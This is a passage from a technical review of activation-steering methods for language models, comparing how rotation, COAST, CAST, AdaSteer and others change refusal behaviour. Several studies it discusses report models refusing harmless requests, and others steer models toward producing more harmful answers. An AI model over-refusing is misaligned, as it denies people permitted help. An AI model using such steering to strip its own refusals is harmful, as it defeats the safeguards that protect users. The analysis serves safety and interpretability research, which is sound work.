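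But a model whose perplexity is 83 times its normal value is still badly broken. Steering was also less effective by then, with a smaller task gain at $\gamma=0.7$ than at 0.5. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved a similar result for addition in a simplified model, where the probability of most target words rises with steering strength, peaks, and then falls as a few words come to dominate. At $\gamma=0.3$, which achieved most of the available gain with far less damage to the model, length made almost no difference. Most of the damage comes from the angle, and extra length only limits it.

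Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's norm sets how much information it can hold, so a strongly steered vector of fixed length can hold little about the rest of the context. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with RMSNorm, which gives the next block the same input whatever the vector's length. The rescaling argument gives a more specific version. Rotating a perpendicular activation to a similarity of 0.7 shrinks its other components by 29%, while the outputs that later blocks add stay the same size. Lengthening the rotated vector by 40% would restore the original balance, and matched addition does this automatically because it leaves those components unchanged. At high $\gamma$, matched addition indeed had much lower perplexity than rotation to the same angle, and often better MMLU scores.

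A longer vector may also help because it reduces the influence of later blocks' outputs. A strong rotation gives those blocks an input unlike any they received in training, so their outputs may be harmful.

Not every comparison shows an effect of length. Plain addition and addition with rescaling also differ only in length, yet their perplexities stayed close at all strengths. Rescaled addition and rotation by a fixed angle both preserve length, but rotation had much higher perplexity at high strengths. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this difference to how the methods distribute the turning across tokens.

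The first token may be especially important to these side effects. In Llama and Qwen models, its activation vector can be far longer than those of other tokens, so adding a fixed vector barely changes its direction, while rotating by a fixed angle changes its direction as much as any other token's. Attention heads often direct surplus attention to this token, so disturbing it could affect the whole text. Repeating the experiment without steering the first token would test whether it does.

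Some evidence favours restoring the norm. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), a step meant to preserve fluency cut the perplexity of additive steering from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. However, the step also limits how far the activation can lie along the steering direction, so the gain may come from a smaller angle.

The benefit of a longer vector probably does not carry over to methods that edit every layer. Lengthening the residual stream by 20% at each of 30 layers would multiply its length by about 240, leaving the later blocks with almost no influence. If the edits were applied after normalisation, the extra length would not accumulate this way, but it would change the scale of every block's input. Neither case has a published test on refusal comparable to this one.

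### Protecting other features

In the experiments above, $v$ stayed fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva also turned $v$ by 0.2 radians (about 11°) while holding the norm and the similarity with $s$ constant. Perplexity rose by 22–23% on average. It rose by 32–43% when they turned $v$ towards directions in which activations vary a lot, and by 15–21% for random directions, although each of these figures comes from only two runs. Changes in some unrelated directions therefore seem to raise perplexity more than changes in others.

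COAST, a method that Nguyen and colleagues published in May 2026, tries to take these differences into account. Let $h$ be an activation scaled to length 1, $d$ the unit steering direction and $x$ the new activation. For another feature with direction $f$, the unintended change is $f^{\top}(x-h)$. COAST defines collateral damage as the average square of this change over all the other features:

$$J(x)=\mathbb{E}_f\!\left[\big(f^{\top}(x-h)\big)^2\right]=(x-h)^{\top}\Sigma\,(x-h),\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb{E}_f\!\left[ff^{\top}\right].$$

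Because nobody has a complete list of a model's features, Nguyen and colleagues replace $\Sigma$ with $\mathbb{E}[hh^{\top}]$, averaged over 100,000 tokens of web text and estimated separately at each point where they edit. This penalizes changes more heavily along directions in which ordinary activations are large. But a large component isn't necessarily important, since it could be nearly the same for every token and so carry little information.

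COAST then minimises $J(x)$ subject to $\lVert x\rVert=1$ and $d^{\top}x=\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the desired similarity. If $d$ is the north pole of a globe, the allowed points form a line of latitude. Spherical interpolation, the formula behind Spherical Steering, takes the shortest route to that latitude. COAST starts where that route ends and moves along the latitude to reduce the damage.

For example, let $d$ be axis 1, $h=(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$ and $\alpha=0.6$, and suppose a squared change along axis 3 does nine times as much damage as one along axis 2. Spherical interpolation shrinks both coordinates in proportion and gives $(0.6,\,0.48,\,0.64)$. The point with the least damage is about $(0.6,\,0.33,\,0.73)$. It shrinks the second coordinate more and the third less, which reduces the damage outside axis 1 by about half.

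Spherical interpolation is optimal if changes in all directions perpendicular to $d$ are equally undesirable. Nguyen and colleagues show that it is also optimal when the goal is to minimise the largest possible change to any other feature, assuming only that those features are nearly perpendicular to $d$. Vu and Nguyen make the same assumption about features, but minimising the largest possible change does not lead to the fixed plane they use.

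### COAST on refusal

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on refusal in four models, using prompts from the same sources as Vu and Nguyen. They report up to 30% more harmful answers than with Angular Steering, and up to 20% higher benchmark accuracy than with addition at the same rate of harmful answers. COAST used a separate refusal direction at each point in the model, while Angular Steering used one direction throughout, so better directions could account for much of the difference between these two methods.

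Spherical interpolation is a fairer baseline because it used the same directions as COAST. The table gives averages over the whole range of steering strengths. Accuracy is the mean across six benchmarks with 100 questions each.

| Model | Harmful answers, interpolation | Harmful answers, COAST | Accuracy, interpolation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
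| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

These differences are too small to show that the collateral weighting helps. Averaging over all strengths may hide a larger benefit at high strengths, where steering does more damage. COAST also took only one optimisation step from the interpolated point, which limits how far the two methods can differ.

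Nguyen and colleagues' choice of target narrows the gap further. They multiply $\alpha$ by the size of the activation's existing similarity to the refusal direction, so steering can reduce or reverse this similarity but not increase its size. For $(3,4,12)$, the most extreme setting gives $(-3,4,12)$, which is Pham and Nguyen's reflection and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. Those coordinates change most at a target of zero, where they grow by 2.8%. Interpolation therefore does little damage for COAST to repair, except where other features overlap with the refusal direction. This may also explain why spherical rotation was so much gentler here than in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, which forced every activation to a similarity as high as 0.7.

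Nguyen and colleagues support their damage measure with results from Qwen2.5-14B, where collateral damage correlated negatively with accuracy on all six benchmarks across different methods and strengths, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But stronger steering moves activations further and also lowers accuracy, so the plain distance between $x$ and $h$ might correlate just as well. Comparing interventions with equal distances would show whether including $\Sigma$ helps predict accuracy.

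### Rotating for several traits at once

Side effects are harder to avoid when steering several features at once, because the edit for one can disturb another. *ORBIT* (June 2026) addresses this problem for tones and personality traits, not refusal. In Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, the directions for a concise tone and an expert tone have a cosine similarity of −0.45, so the two vectors partly cancel when added.

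The method finds a steering plane for each trait and combines the planes into one subspace with perpendicular unit axes, the columns of $E$. For each token, it then picks out the traits on which the activation has a negative coordinate and averages their directions, giving more weight to the most negative ones. With $t$ as the unit vector along this average, the edit is

$$h'=h-EE^{\top}h+\lVert EE^{\top}h\rVert\,t.$$

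This is target-angle rotation in a larger subspace. It leaves the part of an edited activation outside the subspace unchanged and preserves the length of the part inside, so the overall norm stays the same. The new direction inside the subspace depends only on the relative sizes of the activation's negative trait coordinates, so any other differences in direction between activations there are lost.

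The researchers steered three traits at a time in Llama-3.2-3B, from a set that included deception, empathy and humour. A language model's average rating of the traits on a 10-point scale rose from 1.9 to 3.8 with *ORBIT* and to 2.3 with addition. Coherence fell from 93 to 90 out of 100 with *ORBIT* and to 86 with addition. For three tones in Qwen2.5-7B, however, both methods raised the score from 5.2 to 5.6.

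These gains come only partly from rotation. The subspace often contains too little of an activation for rotation to have much effect, so after rotating, *ORBIT* can also push the activation along the trait directions, which changes its norm. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, rotation without this push kept the text coherent but steered weakly.

*ORBIT* suggests that rotation works better than addition on resistant traits because preserving the norm makes it safe to edit every layer, whereas added vectors build up from layer to layer. This is a sound objection to repeated additions in the residual stream, but *ORBIT* edits the normalised inputs to blocks, where an added vector would not enter the residual stream directly either. Adding vectors at those same points would show how much of the advantage comes from rotation rather than from placement.

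## Steering that depends on the input

Another way to limit side effects is conditional steering, which tests each activation and changes only those that pass. A prompt whose activations all fail the test is unaffected. Vu and Nguyen's mask and the gate in Spherical Steering are simple examples.

### Why a condition makes an edit nonlinear

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $z_1$ for how harmful the request looks and $z_2$ for its position along the refusal direction. An edit adds 4 to $z_2$ whenever $z_1$ is above 1:

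$$h'=\begin{cases}(z_1,\;z_2+4) & \text{if } z_1>1,\\ (z_1,\;z_2) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A prompt at $(1.2, 0)$ moves to $(1.2, 4)$, while one at $(0.8, 0)$ stays put. The point halfway between them, $(1, 0)$, also stays put. A linear map, even with a constant added, would send it to $(1, 2)$, halfway between the two results. This piecewise edit is therefore nonlinear, even though each branch only adds a fixed vector (zero in one branch).

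The edit also puts corners in the boundary between refusing and complying. If the model refuses when $z_2$ is above 2, the steered model refuses prompts with $z_2>-2$ where $z_1>1$, and prompts with $z_2>2$ elsewhere. This boundary is a step when plotted over the original activations. The model's own boundary and the test's boundary are both flat, so the corners come entirely from the edit.

Conditional steering can beat unconditional steering for two different reasons. The activations for harmful prompts may lie on a curved surface or in separate clusters, so that no single steering vector works for all of them. Alternatively, one vector may work for every harmful prompt, and the condition helps only by leaving harmless prompts unsteered.

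### Conditional Activation Steering

Most later work on conditional refusal builds on Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. CAST uses two vectors in each layer. It adds the behaviour vector to cause refusal, and uses the condition vector to determine whether to do so.

To find the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each opening, subtracted the overall mean, and took the first principal component. For the condition vector, they used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts from 45 categories and an equal number of harmless Alpaca instructions, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt. PCA does not use the harmful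 and harmless labels, so the condition vector captures harmfulness only if harmfulness is the largest source of variation among the prompts.

The test compares an activation $h$ with its projection onto the condition vector $c$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(h)=\cos\big(h,\;(\hat c^{\top}h)\,\hat c\big)=\frac{|\hat c^{\top}h|}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

The right-hand side is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between $h$ and $c$, so $h$ and $-h$ get the same score. Lee and colleagues also apply the tanh function to the projection, which doesn't change this symmetry. Without tanh, the test divides activations of length 1 with two parallel hyperplanes instead of one. If the cosine similarity has the same sign for all real prompts, only one of the hyperplanes matters and the test is an ordinary linear threshold.

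A grid search selects the layer, the threshold $\theta$, and whether to steer above or below it, to maximize the F1 score on the training prompts. This score combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. For Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model based on Llama 3, the resulting rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. At that threshold, the activation is nearly perpendicular to $c$.

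The test runs once, when the model first processes the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, CAST adds the behaviour vector in a range of later layers for every token of the reply. A reply that becomes harmful partway through doesn't trigger a new test.

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. Each cell of the table gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts, then on harmless ones.

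| Model | Unsteered | Vector always added | Vector added on condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% / 3.0% | 84.4% / 80.6% | 86.7% / 3.2% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2% / 0.6% | 77.1% / 46.0% | 69.8% / 1.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1% / 5.2% | 93.3% / 89.6% | 86.2% / 6.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
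| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8% / 2.4% | 99.1% / 98.6% | 83.3% / 3.0% |

The condition helped only on harmless prompts, where it cut the average refusal rate from 85% to 4%. On harmful prompts, it lowered refusals in six of the seven models, presumably because the test missed some of those prompts. This experiment can't show that different harmful prompts need different steering, because every prompt that passes the test gets the same steering.

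The scoring probably overstates the refusal rates on harmful prompts. An answer counted as a refusal if a classifier labeled it one or if it contained any word or phrase from a list that included "illegal", "harmful" and "consequences", so a compliant answer that used the word "illegal" would count. The test prompts also resembled the training prompts, since both harmless sets came from Alpaca and a language model wrote the harmful training prompts as variations on SORRY-Bench.

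### Combining conditions

Lee and colleagues also combined several conditions into rules, such as refusing a prompt if it is about hate speech or legal advice. Each condition has its own vector, layer and threshold, and the model refuses if any condition is met. To build the vectors, they used a language model to rewrite 1,300 Alpaca instructions into five categories while keeping the sentence structure similar. This makes it harder for a condition to work based on phrasing alone.

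Reversing a comparison turns a condition into its opposite. For example, a rule to refuse everything that is not about health makes the model answer only health questions. Such rules also made models refuse categories not in the training data, such as gambling. They worked better when the permitted category was far from the others in meaning, so restricting a model to hate speech was easier than restricting it to legal opinions. Rules that add refusal for some topics and remove it for others can conflict, and Lee and colleagues found that the conflict weakened the added refusals.

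A rule that refuses if any condition fires works like the polytope detectors described earlier, and each condition adds false alarms. If each of five conditions wrongly fired on 2% of harmless prompts, and the errors were independent, the combined rule would wrongly refuse almost 10% of those prompts.

### New data and borderline prompts

Like the probe thresholds described earlier, CAST's threshold can fail on new data. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (*ALTSTEER*, August 2026) tuned CAST's test on Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to two sets of maths problems and two sets of harmful requests. CAST would make the model refuse many of the maths problems. Latent Guard, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of typical harmful and harmless prompts, missed many harmful prompts.

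Their own test was steadier. It averages the cosine similarity with the refusal direction over all $L$ layers and steers when the average is positive:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\cos\big(h^{(l)},\,v^{(l)}\big)>0.$$

Here $v^{(l)}$ is the difference between the mean activations for harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered. If each layer's activation is scaled to length 1 and the results are joined into one vector, the test's boundary is a single hyperplane, so the improvement didn't require a curved boundary. However, Kwon and colleagues were comparing their own method with its competitors, and they show the result as plots of the scores, without error rates.

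Even on familiar data, the result of CAST's test changes abruptly at its threshold, as Vu and Nguyen's mask does. Two wordings of the same request could get very different answers if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

A gradual gate avoids the jump. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write the general form as

$$h'=h+\alpha\,g(h)\,v,$$

where $g$ is 0 or 1 in CAST and can take any value in between in a later method called DSAS, which uses the output of a probe. The disadvantage is that borderline prompts get only part of the push, which may be too little to change the answer.

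GAPS adds a separate switch for each coordinate of the activation. It steers a coordinate only if that coordinate's values reliably separate desired from undesired examples and its current value looks more like the undesired ones. Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on reducing toxic text and removing concepts, not on refusal. In Gemma-3 4B, 6.5% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.7% with CAST and 2.1% with CAST plus the switches. Adding the switches to CAST left general ability nearly the same. The switches divide the space into many more pieces than CAST's test does, but the edit within each piece is still a fixed shift.

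### AdaSteer and the strength of the push

CAST also misses many jailbreaks, since these disguise harmful requests as ordinary ones. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, address this by setting the strength for each prompt. They use two differences in means, both measured from $m$, the average activation of harmful prompts that the model answers. The rejection direction $d_R$ runs from $m$ to the average of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and the harmfulness direction $d_H$ runs from $m$ to the average of benign prompts that it answers, so it points towards safety. The edit is

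$$h'=h+\lambda_r\,d_R+\lambda_c\,v_H,\qquad \lambda_r=w_r\,d_R^{\top}(h-m)+b_r,\qquad \lambda_c=w_c\,d_H^{\top}(h-m)+b_c.$$

The term with $\lambda_r$ pushes towards refusal, and the term with $\lambda_c$ pushes back towards compliance when a prompt looks safe.

The formula for $\lambda_r$ comes from what Zhao and colleagues call the Rejection Law. The further a jailbreak lies from refusal along $d_R$, the stronger the push it needs, in an almost linear relationship. A flat boundary predicts exactly this. If the model refuses when $d_R^{\top}(h-m)$ exceeds $\tau$, adding $\lambda d_R$ raises that quantity by $\lambda\lVert d_R\rVert^2$, so the required strength is

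$$\lambda=\frac{\tau-d_R^{\top}(h-m)}{\lVert d_R\rVert^2}.$$

The Rejection Law is thus evidence for the linear account of refusal, at least roughly, since the experiments steered all layers at once.

The table compares AdaSteer with CAST on seven types of jailbreak and on two sets of benign prompts that sound alarming.

| Model | Jailbreaks blocked: unsteered | CAST | AdaSteer | Benign prompts answered: unsteered | CAST | AdaSteer |
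|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6% | 63.4% | 91.9% | 94.4% | 95.0% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 42.0% | 91.7% | 95.0% | 95.6% | 91.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% | 34.1% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |

The paper gives an average of 38.1% for unsteered Llama, but the seven rates it lists average 44.6%, the figure used here. AdaSteer blocked far more jailbreaks than CAST in all three models, though the share of benign prompts that Qwen answered fell by about 4 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues tuned AdaSteer on a small set of jailbreaks, separate from the test prompts, so the results may not hold for very different attacks.

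The average positions in Llama show why one direction wasn't enough. Along $d_R$, ordinary instructions averaged −51, while jailbreaks averaged between −75 and −26 depending on the type of attack, so no single threshold separates them. Along $d_H$, the averages for benign prompts were all between 6 and 18, and those for jailbreaks were between −26 and −13. A second straight direction therefore separates the averages, and no curve is needed. This fits the earlier finding by Zhao, Huang and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

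Both steering terms in AdaSteer move the activation along the same line, because the paper's formula, $v_H=d_R\,(d_R^{\top}d_H)$, makes $v_H$ a multiple of $d_R$. The harmfulness direction $d_H$ only helps determine how far the activation moves.

The edit may also be nearly linear. The formulas above make it a linear map plus a constant for the activation that sets the strengths. A linear map can still move different prompts by different amounts. For example, the map that sends $(z_1,z_2)$ to $(z_1,\,z_2+4z_1)$ moves a prompt with $z_1=2$ by 8 and doesn't move one with $z_1=0$. Zhao and colleagues report average values of $\lambda_r$ that level off at about 0.08 instead of following a straight line, so they may also have imposed a minimum strength, which would make the edit piecewise, but again by design.

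### Following the local density of each class

AdaSteer changes the length of the push, while *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (COBRAS), from July 2026, also changes its direction. It scales activations to length 1, so that they lie on a sphere, and compares each one with stored examples of desired and undesired behaviour. At a point $x$ on the sphere, the steering direction is

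$$v(x)=\sum_i w_i^{+}(x)\,\log_x(h_i^{+})-\sum_j w_j^{-}(x)\,\log_x(h_j^{-}),$$

where $\log_x(h)$ is an arrow at $x$ that points along the sphere towards $h$, with a length equal to the distance. The desired examples $h_i^{+}$ attract the activation, and the undesired examples $h_j^{-}$ repel it. Nearby examples get larger weights. The weights also depend on a transport plan, which matches undesired examples to desired ones at low total distance. COBRAS takes several short steps, recalculates the direction after each one, and finally restores the activation's original length.

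In a limiting case, $v(x)$ points in the direction that most steeply increases the log ratio of the two classes' densities. If the classes were Gaussians with the same covariance in Euclidean space, this direction would be the same everywhere, and a fixed vector would work just as well. How much COBRAS outperforms a fixed vector is therefore a rough indication of how much the local arrangement of the two classes matters.

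The experiments covered truthfulness, helpfulness and toxicity, but not refusal. On TruthfulQA, COBRAS raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 43.0% to 68.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, while additive steering with a fixed vector reached 61.0%. Across the four models, the fixed vector achieved 59% to 89% of COBRAS's gain. The rest of the gain could reflect curved classes, separate flat clusters, or better control of steering strength.

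COBRAS also has a support gate, which weakens steering on unfamiliar prompts. It scores how close the prompt's activation is to the stored examples of both classes and finds the share $r$ of reference prompts that are closer. Steering then has the strength

$$g=\min\left(1,\;\frac{1-r}{1-p}\right).$$

With $p=0.7$, a prompt less familiar than 85% of the reference prompts is steered at half the usual strength, and a prompt less familiar than all of them is not steered. The model computes $g$ at the end of the prompt and uses that value for the whole answer.

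The gate still allows some steering on other datasets that resemble the stored examples. In Llama, with stored examples from TruthfulQA, steering kept 7% of its strength on grade-school maths and almost none on MMLU, but 31% and 50% on two sets of trivia questions. Only the trivia prompts used the same instruction as TruthfulQA, so the gate may be responding partly to the prompt format. Raising $p$ to 0.9 improved the TruthfulQA score, but accuracy on one trivia set fell from 67.1% without steering to 60.3%.

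The support gate has a curved boundary because it encloses the region around the stored examples. But it tests whether a prompt resembles those examples, not whether it is harmful. If the gate were used to strengthen refusal, a new type of jailbreak could fall outside that region and not be steered.

### Refusals triggered by emotional wording

Some prompts need different treatment because of their tone. In *EmoRSS* (October 2026), Miao, Ma and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 512 requests, one opening with a calm sentence and the other with a distressed one. The distressed opening raised the refusal rate for benign requests from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B.

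Miao and colleagues corrected this with a fixed vector. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They picked the 32 directions that aligned best with a linear refusal probe and measured how distressed wording changed the model's use of them. The average change gives one vector, $v_{\text{emo}}$, and the edit subtracts a multiple of it:

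$$h'=h-\rho\,v_{\text{emo}}.$$

This is ordinary additive steering. It does not depend on the input, so it would also push calm requests away from refusal unless a separate check restricted it to distressed ones.

At $\rho=1$, which removes the measured shift, refusals of distressed benign requests fell only to 18.8% in Llama and 18.0% in Qwen. The main results use $\rho=20$ for Llama and $\rho=10$ for Qwen, which reduced refusals to 7.3% in both. For Llama, this is well below the 17.2% for calm requests, so the edit does more than undo the effect of distress. Miao and colleagues describe the larger values as amplified steering. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at zero in Llama and rose from 0.5% to 2.1% in Qwen. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU also fell from 65.0% to 61.5%.

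They conclude that a single refusal direction can't capture the emotional shift, because steering along the probe's direction reduced refusals less than steering along $v_{\text{emo}}$ at a matched strength. But $v_{\text{emo}}$ is also a single direction, so the comparison shows that one direction worked better than another and gives no evidence of curvature.

### Over-refusal that varies by task

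The clearest evidence that different prompts need different directions comes from over-refusal, when a model refuses a harmless request. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B tasks such as translating an alarming sentence or judging its sentiment. They computed one direction from refusals of harmful requests and another from over-refusals. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.41 at layer 17.

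Activations at layer 12 grouped mainly by task. The over-refusals lay close to the answered prompts for the same task and did not form a separate cluster. The direction from answered to refused prompts also varied with the task. However, the main analysis had only 48 over-refusals, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis, so the comparison of directions rests on only two tasks.

Ablating the harmful-refusal direction reduced over-refusals from 55% to 25%, but it also reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. A method that steers differently for each task was more selective. It eliminated over-refusals but still reduced refusals of harmful requests to 30%, a loss of more than half of the correct refusals. Maskey and colleagues report single runs without error estimates.

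Pooling all the tasks could make this pattern look curved even if each task had its own straight direction. Choosing the right direction doesn't require a curved boundary either, since a linear probe identified the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by the sixth. Each task's shared instructions make it easy to identify. A conditional method could therefore detect the task with a linear test and then apply a fixed push.

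Testing whether a class is curved would require looking within a single task. Researchers could estimate the best push separately for prompts in different parts of the task's cluster, keep its length constant, and try each push on new prompts from every part. If the best direction changed gradually across the cluster, and pushes worked best near where they were estimated, a curved surface would be a good explanation. If one direction worked equally well everywhere, the condition would be useful only for choosing which prompts to steer. None of these studies ran such a test.
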